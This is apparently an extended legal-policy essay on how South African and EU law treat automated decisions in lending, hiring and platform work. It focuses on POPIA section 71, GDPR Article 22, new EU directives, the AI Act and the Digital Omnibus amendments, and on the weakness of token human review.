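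Human involvement also has purposes that have little to do with prediction. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of the fairness that human oversight should provide. These concerns are close to those behind the first laws on automated decisions, which were also meant to let people take part in decisions about them. A loan applicant may value a chance to explain her circumstances to someone who can respond, even if that person then refuses the loan for good reasons.

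But having a reviewer is not enough to serve these purposes. Researchers could ask applicants whether they felt that someone had listened and whether they learned who was responsible, which a count of corrected errors would not show.

Involving a human can even weaken accountability. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system matched him with a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the police officers, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The officers had made a serious mistake, and the department disciplined them. But the department's leaders had decided to use the system, and the chief had acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time.

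## South Africa's rule in force, 2020 to 2026

Section 71 took effect on 1 July 2020, and organisations then had a year to bring their processing into line with POPIA. The Information Regulator gained its enforcement powers on 1 July 2021, according to its *Regulator Approves Codes of Conduct for the Banking and Credit Reporting Sectors* (2022). By December 2026, neither the Regulator nor any South African court appeared to have published a decision applying section 71. Lenders mostly interpret it themselves, with help from two industry codes.

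### What the Regulator can do

An applicant who thinks a lender has broken section 71 can complain to the Regulator. If the Regulator agrees, it can issue an enforcement notice ordering the lender to change its practice by a deadline. The applicant can also sue for damages without proving that the lender acted intentionally or negligently. But she would have to prove her loss, which is hard if the lender might lawfully have refused her anyway.

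Under POPIA, the Regulator can fine a lender that breaches section 71 only if the lender fails to obey an enforcement notice in time. The maximum fine is R10 million. The Regulator has pointed out this weakness in its powers, according to Werksmans' *The regulator is watching* (2026). It issued its first fine in July 2023, after the Department of Justice failed to comply with a notice about its cyber security, as Engineering News' *Landmark Information Regulator fine sets the tone for SA data protection* explains. A lender that relies on token review can therefore wait until the Regulator objects, then change its procedure and pay nothing. In August 2026 the Regulator said it was considering asking Parliament for the power to fine immediately, as under the GDPR.

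The Information Regulator's *Enforcement Notices* lists seven notices under POPIA between May 2023 and May 2026, to recipients including the police, a pharmacy chain and WhatsApp. None is known to rest on section 71. Its *FT Rams Consulting Enforcement Notice* (2024) mentions the section, but only in a list of possible breaches, and that case was about unwanted marketing emails. The 2026 notice went to a college that had broken the general conditions and failed to report security breaches, according to Dullabh's *Information Regulator's first enforcement notice for 2026* (2026).

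People rarely know when software has made a decision about them, which is probably one reason for the lack of cases. About a tenth of the more than 3,800 complaints the Regulator received in the previous year concerned direct marketing, such as unwanted sales calls, which people recognise at once. An applicant refused by software, however, gets an ordinary letter. The lack of cases is therefore poor evidence that lenders comply.

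It also leaves careful lenders unsure whether their reviewers do enough. Pinsent Masons' *South African privacy law and global regulation can shape employers’ AI governance* suggests using the GDPR to interpret POPIA. This works for shared terms such as "solely", but it cannot supply rights that section 71 lacks, such as human review on request. In May 2026 the Regulator's chairperson, Pansy Tlakula, argued that POPIA should remain the legal backbone of AI regulation, according to Juta's *POPIA and AI*. If POPIA keeps that role, the Regulator will have to start explaining what section 71 means.

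### The codes for banks and credit bureaus

The Regulator has approved two codes of conduct that could permit automated decisions under section 71, one for the Banking Association South Africa (BASA) and one for the Credit Bureau Association. Both took effect on 4 November 2022. When it approved them, the Regulator said that they outline how to protect people's interests where automated decisions affect them.

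A member bank can therefore probably rely on its code to let software refuse loans, as long as it takes the measures in the code. Although the Regulator calls the codes "voluntary accountability tools", they bind the associations' members. A breach of a code counts as a breach of POPIA's conditions for lawful processing, and the Regulator can act on it in the same way.

POPIA does not list the measures that a code must contain. A court would probably treat the duties attached to the contract exception as a minimum, because otherwise an industry could avoid them by writing itself a weaker code.

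The codes also leave out many lenders. They covered 30 of the 44 registered credit bureaus and the 33 banks that BASA represented, according to the register in the Information Regulator's *Codes of Conducts*. A microlender or a furniture shop that sells on credit is outside the banking code and has to use the contract exception.

The Banking Association South Africa (BASA) reports each year on its members' compliance. Its *Annual Regulatory Report* (2026) records that 26 banks had signed statements of compliance and one had not. The banks had to consider 15 areas, including automated decision-making. An independent ombud closed 12 privacy complaints, three of them in the customer's favour, after 78 days on average. The complaint themes BASA listed included disclosure of information to the wrong person, debt collection and marketing, but not automated decisions. BASA reported no systemic problems.

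These figures show almost nothing about automated refusals. A signed statement doesn't show how many loans software refused, how many applicants responded or how often a response changed the result. Banks could presumably count all three. The codes come up for review in November 2027, and the Regulator could ask for these counts then without waiting for new legislation.

### What protects people when a human decides

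If an official refuses someone a social grant, the applicant can rely on the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act of 2000 (PAJA). Before deciding, the agency must normally tell her what it proposes to decide and let her respond. She can request written reasons within 90 days of learning of the decision, and the agency then has another 90 days to provide them. If it doesn't, a court reviewing the refusal presumes that the agency had no good reason, unless the agency proves otherwise.

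PAJA applies whether or not software took part, so an applicant can use it to challenge token review without arguing over whether the decision was "solely" automated. A court can set aside a decision if the official ignored relevant considerations, and an official who confirms a recommendation without opening the file has very likely done so. The main obstacle is the cost of going to court, which the applicant must generally do within 180 days. If she wins, the court will usually send the case back to the agency rather than award the grant itself.

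The National Credit Act of 2005 covers ordinary commercial loans, which the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act (PAJA) does not. If an applicant asks, the lender must tell her in writing the "dominant reason" for refusing her. If the lender relied on an adverse record from a credit bureau, it must also tell her how to contact the bureau. She can inspect her record and challenge any mistakes, and the bureau must find credible evidence for a disputed entry or remove it.

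This helps an applicant whose data are wrong, even if a loan officer studied her file, but it helps much less if the data are right. A lender can give a low credit score as the dominant reason without explaining the score, and does not have to hear her or reconsider. The Act also lets lenders choose their own scoring models, as long as they do not assess risk on grounds such as race or gender. An applicant would find it hard to check whether a lender had complied from a one-line reason.

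In employment, the protection depends on whether the person already has the job. South African labour law requires a fair reason and a fair procedure for a dismissal, so an employer normally has to let the worker respond to the allegations. Pinsent Masons says this resembles the chance to make representations under section 71, and that one procedure can satisfy both. In one of its examples, an AI system issues warnings for lateness. If the software only counted late arrivals, it might not produce a profile, so section 71 might not apply, but the worker could still challenge the warning as unfair.

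A rejected job applicant generally has no right to a hearing or to reasons from a private employer. Employment equity law protects her from discrimination and restricts psychological tests that are unreliable or biased, but she first has to suspect that something went wrong. Cogger and Laubscher, in *South Africa AI in the workplace POPIA considerations*, regard section 71 as the POPIA provision most directly relevant to AI-driven decisions about staff. If an employer has a recruiter read each application properly, section 71 no longer applies, and the applicant has little else to rely on.

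Besides the rights of access and correction, POPIA's general conditions include a duty to notify. A bureau that corrects a record in a way that affects decisions about someone must, where reasonably practicable, tell the organisations that received the old version. A lender would then learn of the mistake but would not have to reopen the application.

Novazi also discusses the Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000, which lets people request records from a company if they need them to exercise or protect a right. A loan applicant could use it to request the log of what a clerk opened before refusing her. The lender might reply that she has no right under section 71 to exercise or protect, because a human made the decision. That reply would be circular, since the log is the best evidence of whether a human did make it.

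On paper, a loan applicant loses less protection through human involvement in South Africa than under the GDPR alone, which gives her no right to reasons for a human-involved refusal. This is partly because of the National Credit Act and partly because section 71 gives her fewer rights to lose, with no right to human review. The difference between the two systems is smaller when the EU's other legislation is included. Many member states, for instance, also require public bodies to hear people and give reasons. In both places, applicants for private-sector jobs have much less protection when a human is involved. And as long as nobody enforces section 71, a South African refused by software may be no better off in practice than one refused by a human.

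### A lender with a clerk

Suppose a furniture shop that sells on credit buys scores from a credit bureau. In one month, 800 applicants score below the shop's cut-off of 600. A clerk sees each score with a recommendation to refuse, and confirms 792 of the recommendations. One of the 792 refused applicants scored 585 because the bureau still lists a debt she has paid off.

Whether section 71 helps her depends on how a court reads it:

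| Reading of section 71 | Who took a solely automated decision | What she can demand under section 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human step is enough to avoid it | Nobody | Nothing |
| The human must have had real influence | The shop | The logic and a chance to respond, from the shop |
| The SCHUFA reasoning | The bureau | The logic and a chance to respond, from the bureau |

The refusal probably affects her to a substantial degree, and the score is a profile of her creditworthiness, so the dispute is about the word "solely". The shop would argue that its clerk took the decision, but that argument may fail even on a literal reading. The section applies to a decision *based* solely on automated processing, and if the clerk looked only at the score, the refusal was based solely on that processing, even though a person confirmed it.

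The shop's literal argument would be stronger if the clerk had also glanced at the applicant's payslip. The refusal would then arguably rest partly on the payslip, even if it made no difference. A court could still reject the argument by applying Bygrave's test of whether the clerk had any real influence. The eight approvals suggest that the clerk had the authority to disagree, but not that anyone considered this woman's application.

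If the refusal was solely automated, the shop needs the contract exception, because the banking code doesn't cover the shop. It could then find it hard to explain the logic to her, since only the bureau knows how the score was calculated.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The shop refused 99% of the applicants who scored below its cut-off, so this score would almost certainly qualify. The bureau would then need its own exception. It could use its association's code if it is a member, or perhaps the contract exception, which covers decisions taken "in connection with" a contract and does not expressly require the bureau to be a party.

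South African courts are free to reject this reasoning, and the case for it is somewhat weaker there than in the EU. The Court of Justice relied partly on a phrase in the GDPR's preamble that has no equivalent in POPIA. The National Credit Act also provides some of the protection the Court feared would be missing, because it lets the applicant find the bureau and have the old debt removed.

But suppose her record was correct and the bureau's model had lowered her score because she had changed jobs twice. She would have no error to correct, and the shop could truthfully tell her that the dominant reason was her score. Only the bureau could explain what had lowered it, and the SCHUFA reasoning would give her a right to that explanation. The gap that worried the Court of Justice therefore still exists in South Africa for people who dispute how a bureau assessed them, so a South African court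 would have good reason to follow the judgment.

### Proposals for reform

Novazi proposes amending section 71 to define meaningful human oversight. A reviewer would have to reason independently, be able to override the software and be accountable for the result. The furniture shop's clerk would fail the first requirement. This definition would discourage token review, but an employer could still avoid the section by having a recruiter read the applications and then follow the software's score for most of them.

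Novazi's proposed right to an explanation would make more difference, because it would apply even when a human had taken some part in the decision. Organisations would have to disclose the main factors behind a particular result as well as how the system works in general. The applicant who had changed jobs twice could then find out why her score was low, regardless of the clerk's role. This would remove one of the main advantages a lender gains from involving a human.

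A third proposal would require organisations to show, in regular evaluations and reports to the Regulator, that human oversight was more than a formality. This would give the Regulator evidence that only the organisations now hold. But the Regulator expects about 3,000 reports of security breaches in the current financial year, and might not have time to read thousands of reports on human oversight as well. It could start with banks and credit bureaus, whose associations already report to it.

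Alkalay argues in *The Regulation of Automated Decision Making and Profiling* that neither POPIA nor the GDPR deals adequately with "ambient intelligence", meaning computers and biometric sensors built into people's surroundings. Such systems could infer things people never disclosed and manipulate their emotions and behaviour. For example, a shop display might change its message to suit a customer's inferred mood without ever making a decision that affects the customer to a substantial degree. Section 71 of POPIA would then not apply, and a stricter definition of human oversight would not change that. Rules for such systems would have to restrict the profiling itself.

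### Human oversight in the national AI policy

In April 2026 the government published the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for comment. The draft treated human control over AI as a foundational requirement, according to Fasken's *South Africa publishes draft national artificial intelligence policy for public comment* (2026), and called for systems that people could understand. It also proposed several new institutions, including an AI regulatory authority and an ombudsperson. Bowmans notes that it envisaged a role for the Information Regulator.

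The news outlet News24 then discovered that some of the academic sources in the draft did not exist. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, about two weeks after publication, saying that the failure had compromised its credibility. DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) states that at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious and suggests that AI tools had generated the text without proper checks. The withdrawal became formal on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

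The draft had called for "vigilant human oversight", and Cabinet had approved it for publication. Ministers could hardly have checked every reference, but somebody should have done so before the document reached them. As with the shop's clerk, the final approval meant little because nobody had done the checks it implied.

Pinsent Masons expects "human in the loop" requirements to return in the next version. On their own, these requirements could weaken the position of people affected by automated decisions. If a new rule required lenders to involve a human in every refusal, and the human's role was real enough, section 71 would no longer apply, and applicants would lose the explanation and the chance to respond it can provide. A policy that requires human involvement should therefore also give people an explanation and a chance to respond when a human takes part.

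The government has not yet published a redrafted AI policy. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the redraft was due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. According to *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026), officials told Parliament's communications committee in November that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft. Members of the committee are now considering a dedicated AI Act, which, unlike a policy, could amend section 71.

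## Changes to the dividing line in EU legislation, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the EU has adopted laws on consumer credit, platform work and artificial intelligence that give people rights when software contributes to certain decisions, even if a human is meaningfully involved. But the European Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR to make it easier for companies to leave a decision to software alone.

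Courts have had almost no chance to interpret the new rights. Member states had to apply the credit rules from 20 November 2026 and the platform rules from 2 December 2026, and the EU has postponed the main duties in the AI Act until December 2027.

### Consumer credit

Directive (EU) 2023/2225 covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Article 18 requires lenders to assess whether an applicant is likely to repay. If the assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", the applicant has a right to human intervention. She can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give the lender her own view, and ask it to review the assessment and the loan decision.

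"Involves" sets a much lower threshold than "solely". All three refusals in the loan example meet it, because the bank's software calculated a score each time. The applicant whose file an officer re-examined has the same rights as one the software refused, and neither has to prove what the officer did. When a lender rejects an application, it must also tell the applicant whether the assessment was automated and how to contest the decision.

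The lender must give the explanation even if a credit agency calculated the score. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency has to explain a score only if the lender drew strongly on it. The directive has no such condition, so a lender that buys scores will need enough information from the agency to explain them, presumably through their contract.

Article 18 also helps some people who received a loan, because the new right attaches to the assessment rather than to a refusal. The customer in Bygrave's example, who received a loan on poor terms, could now ask for a review. Another article requires lenders to tell consumers when they have used automated processing to personalise an offer.

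Lenders may not use sensitive data, such as health records, or data from social networks in the assessment. Both bans apply whether or not an officer reads the file, while the GDPR's stricter limits on sensitive data apply only to solely automated decisions.

Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and does not require a different officer to carry it out, so the officer who refused an applicant could review her file and refuse her again. The article also does not restrict automation, but a lender that wants software alone to refuse loans still needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

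### Platform work

Directive (EU) 2024/2831 protects people who work through digital platforms such as Uber, whether they are employees or self-employed. It applies to automated systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect these people, including decisions about pay, assignments and accounts.

Under Article 11, a driver can demand an explanation of any such decision and discuss it with a contact person at the platform. If the platform blocks the driver's account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The driver can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

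These rules would have changed the result for the driver in the Amsterdam appeal who had an interview with Uber and therefore could not claim information about automated decision-making. Under the directive, all four drivers would be entitled to written reasons.

Article 10 is even stricter, because a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, with no exception for contracts or consent. The automatic deactivation of a dead Foodinho rider's account would break this rule.

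However, the directive does not define what it means for a human to take a decision. A platform can no longer avoid giving an explanation by having a reviewer merely click through alerts, but it could claim that the click satisfies the requirement for a human decision. Courts would have good reason to reject this claim, since a person who only confirms the software's result has not really taken a decision.

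The directive's other requirements make such a claim harder to defend. The people who oversee a platform's systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. As far as the studies show, the Polish job-centre clerks who feared trouble with their supervisors had no comparable protection. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how decisions their systems take or support affect workers, and involve the workers' representatives.

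The directive's main limitation is that it covers only people who work through platforms. A warehouse employee whose shifts depend on similar software has to rely on the GDPR, employment law and eventually the AI Act.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, managing staff, assessing creditworthiness, school admissions and eligibility for public benefits. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so software that scores job candidates remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision.

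Three articles matter most for human involvement:

- **Article 14** is for the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.
- **Article 26** is for the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also inform people when a listed system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.
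- **Article 86** is for the person affected. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed system, that person can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects which, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Even if a recruiter had read her application for ten minutes, the employer would have to tell the job candidate whose foreign degree the software did not recognise that it used the software. If she asked, it would also have to explain how the score contributed to her rejection. Levitina had asked for a similar duty to tell people whenever software took part. It is unclear whether the employer would also have to reveal how long the recruiter spent on the application. A good argument for disclosure is that nobody can properly explain the system's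 role without explaining what was left for the human to do.

The candidate still could not make the employer reconsider, because Article 86 contains no right to human review or to contest the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already require the explanation, so it adds most in areas such as recruitment, which have no special directive.

The AI Act could even deprive a rejected job applicant of the right to human intervention, which she would have had after an openly automated rejection. An employer that takes Article 26 seriously will train its recruiters and give them real authority over the results. If they use that authority, she gets an explanation under the Act but loses the right to human intervention.

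The EU postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, in a part of the reform package separate from the proposed GDPR amendments. Member states' ambassadors confirmed the agreement on the postponement on 13 May (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*), and the new dates have been in force since July (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The postponement was designed for the chapter on high-risk systems, which contains Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so read literally, it has probably applied since August 2026. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the postponed chapter. An employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so candidates can hardly rely on Article 86 before December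 2027. Even then, the Act generally exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, so software that an employer bought in 2025 could stay outside the rules for years. Public authorities, however, have a final deadline.

### Where the word "solely" still matters

| Provision | What triggers it | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based *solely* on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A prohibition with three exceptions; human intervention, a hearing and a right to contest | May 2018 |
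| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing | An explanation, a hearing and a review | 20 November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | An automated system *takes or supports* a decision that significantly affects the worker | An explanation and a review; a human must decide to block an account | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk AI system | Systems designed for oversight, competent overseers and notice to the person | 2 December 2027 |
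| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision *on the basis of* a listed system's output, with serious effects | An explanation | August 2026 on its wording, but probably of little use before December 2027 |

All three newer laws have dropped the requirement that software act alone, but each covers only certain fields or uses. Private renting is not among the AI Act's high-risk uses, and neither directive covers it. If the housing company's software decides which 100 applications reach a manager, an applicant ranked 400th still has to argue that the ranking was itself a solely automated decision. Someone rejected by a car insurer is in the same position, because the only types of insurance on the Act's list are life and health insurance.

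Both directives also depend on national legislation. If a member state is late in passing it, an applicant generally cannot enforce the directive against a private lender or platform.

### The Commission's proposal for Article 22

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital legislation, on 19 November 2025. Its version of Article 22 would have replaced the right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions with a rule that decisions with serious effects "may" rest solely on automated processing, but "only where" the contract, law or consent exception applies.

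Digital rights and workers' organisations objected to this change of form. EDRi (2026) argued in a position paper that it would remove a prohibition that has limited exceptions, weaken the necessity test and reduce human intervention to a formality. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warned that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

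The two forms are logically closer than these criticisms suggest, because a rule that permits something only under three conditions forbids it in every other case. The proposed wording would even have confirmed that Article 22 applies whether or not someone invokes it.

The form could still influence how courts treat doubtful cases. Courts normally interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, so a bank that relies on the contract exception today starts at a disadvantage. If the article began by stating what companies may do, a bank could argue that courts should not read the article's conditions so narrowly. People might also find it harder to recognise a rule addressed to companies as one of their own rights.

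The more important change was to the contract exception. The Commission wanted a solely automated decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

### What "necessary" would mean

Under the regulators' current test, automation can be unnecessary if a human could make the decision, because that can be a less intrusive method. For example, a lender that receives a few applications a day would struggle to show that it needs automation, because its staff could read them.

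In recital 38, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the Commission gave legal certainty as the aim of the change. The fact that a human could also take the decision would not prevent a company from leaving it to software. If several automated solutions were equally effective, the company should use the least intrusive one.

The effect depends on the case, as some invented examples show:

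| Situation | Regulators' current test | With the proposed clarification |
|---|---|---|
| A lender receives 40 applications a month and has an officer with time to read them | Automation is not necessary | It could be necessary |
| An employer receives 1,200 applications for one job | Doubtful | Probably necessary |
| An employer receives tens of thousands of applications, most of them irrelevant | Probably necessary | Necessary |
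| A lender's software uses location history, although income and debts alone predict repayment equally well | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| The same software predicts repayment very slightly better than income and debts alone | Doubtful | Possibly necessary |

The last two rows show a weakness in the recital's safeguard, which requires a company to choose the less intrusive system only when the alternatives are equally effective. A lender could therefore defend a program that collects far more data by pointing to a tiny gain in accuracy. The comparison would no longer include a decision by an officer.

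The recital also doesn't explain what would make automation necessary if the possibility of a human decision no longer counts against it. A bank might cite lower costs, more consistent decisions or customers who expect an answer within minutes, but almost any online lender could make those arguments. If they were enough, "necessary" would mean mainly that the company needs to take *some* decision before it signs or performs the contract. That would exclude a lender that scores its existing customers for an unrelated purpose, but few lenders that score applicants.

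### The arguments for and against the change

The best argument for the Commission's position is that the contract exception would rarely apply if the current test were read strictly. A bank can nearly always hire more loan officers. If the possibility of a human decision made automation unnecessary, the exception would cover only companies with more decisions than their staff could ever make, and a large bank could automate decisions that a small one could not. Industry groups have also complained that regulators interpret Article 22 too broadly. They can add Thouvenin and colleagues' point about quality, since the availability of a human alternative is a poor reason to forbid software that makes better decisions.

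Supporters of strong data protection might accept another argument for an easier contract exception. A bank that cannot show that automation is necessary has a reason to add a token human review. An easier exception would weaken that reason. The bank could openly use software to refuse an applicant, and would then owe her the information and safeguards that come with a solely automated decision. She might be better off than if an officer spent 72 seconds on her file.

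This depends on banks providing the safeguards and on applicants using them. A bank that wants to avoid explaining its scores would still have a reason to claim human involvement. The change might also lead some banks whose officers now do careful work to replace them with software and a complaints desk. Applicants who never complain would then lose a review that might have helped them.

The EU's data protection authorities delivered their joint opinion on the omnibus on 10 February 2026. The dispute over the definition of personal data received most of the attention. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, quoted by White, wanted any changes to the GDPR to "actually clarify obligations and bring legal certainty" while keeping a high level of protection. Recital 38 only partly meets that standard, because it settles whether a human alternative rules out automation,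 but companies and applicants would still have to guess what else "necessary" requires. It would also override the authorities' guidelines on the point that restricts lenders most.

### The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, has gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling determined the result. This puts into statute much of what EU regulators and courts had to infer from the word "solely". But the Act permits most such decisions without a special exception. A bank no longer has to show that automation is necessary before software refuses a loan, although it must inform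 the applicant and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so it could later move the dividing line without a new Act.

### How the Council changed the text

Member states resisted the Commission's version from the start. The Council's Cypriot Presidency circulated a first compromise on 20 February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed it because it appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22 and the narrower definition of personal data. EDRi's blog post *The Digital Omnibus* described the proposal to weaken Article 22 as "no longer present".

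In April 2026, the Presidency offered a compromise that kept the prohibition and its "rights-based nature", according to its note to the member states, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Recital 38 still stated that a decision need not be one that only software could take. The member states thus rejected the form the Commission had proposed but kept this statement, which matters more to a lender.

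The next draft, dated 21 May, is the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 22 again begins with the data subject's right, and the safeguards for decisions based on contract or consent are the same as in current law. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that this right had also been added to recital 38. The recital's sentence about human alternatives remained.

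The May draft also made a change to the contract exception that could make it stricter. The current article requires "the decision" to be necessary for the contract. On a literal reading, a lender could nearly always meet this requirement, because it has to decide before it lends, but regulators interpreted the exception as requiring automation to be necessary. The May draft requires "such processing" to be necessary, which puts the regulators' interpretation into the article. The recital, however, loosens this test. A court could reconcile the article and the recital by holding that a company needs a good reason to automate but does not fail the test merely because a human could have done the work.

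Much would therefore depend on the recital, which is not binding. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary on the Council's drafts, criticises the move of several planned GDPR reforms into recitals and regulators' guidance. But a recital can strongly influence how a court reads a vague article. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice relied partly on a recital to hold that a credit score can be a decision. A bank would certainly cite recital 38, and a regulator that wanted to keep the old test would need to explain why the recital did not apply.

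Two other parts of the May draft affect people who want to know whether a human really decided about them. The Commission had wanted to let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting personal data. A company might then have refused a driver who asked for access logs to prove in court that human review was only a token step. The May draft instead requires the company to demonstrate an "abusive intention". This is a better rule for the driver, but recital 35 gives an intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as an example of abuse. Companies facing a lawsuit will probably try to rely on that phrase, although gathering evidence for a fair trial hardly harms the procedure.

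The other change, in the May draft, would exempt some businesses from providing a full privacy notice if their data processing is simple and they have a direct relationship with their customers. A business that takes solely automated decisions under Article 22 could not use this exemption. The distinction between solely automated and human-involved decisions would therefore have a new consequence, but a small one, because the exemption also excludes complex or high-risk processing and would be of little use to banks or large employers.

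The June draft failed to win enough support. Business federations called it "unacceptable" in their *Joint Business Statement* (2026) because they thought the whole package had moved too far from the Commission's aim to simplify the rules. Tar (2026) reported in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* that the Presidency withdrew the text from the ambassadors' meeting of 26 June. Germany had led a group of eight countries that wanted more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a statement by the Czech industry association AAVIT.

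The Irish Presidency then took over, and the member states agreed on a negotiating mandate on 21 October, in document ST 14756/26. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White's summary of the mandate covers personal data, AI training, cookies and security incidents but does not mention Article 22. The member states may have stopped arguing about that article, but its omission from the summary does not prove that the May wording survived unchanged. A lender planning new software should therefore check the contract exception and recital 38 in the mandate itself.

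### Parliament's position and the timetable

The European Parliament has not yet adopted its own position. On 25 June 2026, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report as a starting point for amendments. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decision-making from an earlier text. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described Parliament's political camps as still far apart on the package.

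Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. It can begin negotiating with the Council and the Commission only after that, and any part of the text could change before the three institutions agree. For Article 22, Parliament could accept the Council's approach, delete the sentence about human alternatives or add a definition of human involvement, which would be new because none of the known drafts defines "solely".

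The order in which the reforms take effect will matter to job applicants. Under the May draft, the regulation would enter into force immediately after publication, with transition periods where appropriate. If the institutions reach agreement by mid-2027 and Article 22 has no transition period, employers could rely on an easier contract exception several months before the AI Act requires them to provide trained overseers and disclose their use of scoring software to candidates. Borrowers would be better protected, at least in member states that have implemented the credit directive, because their right to an explanation and a review does not depend on whether software decided alone.
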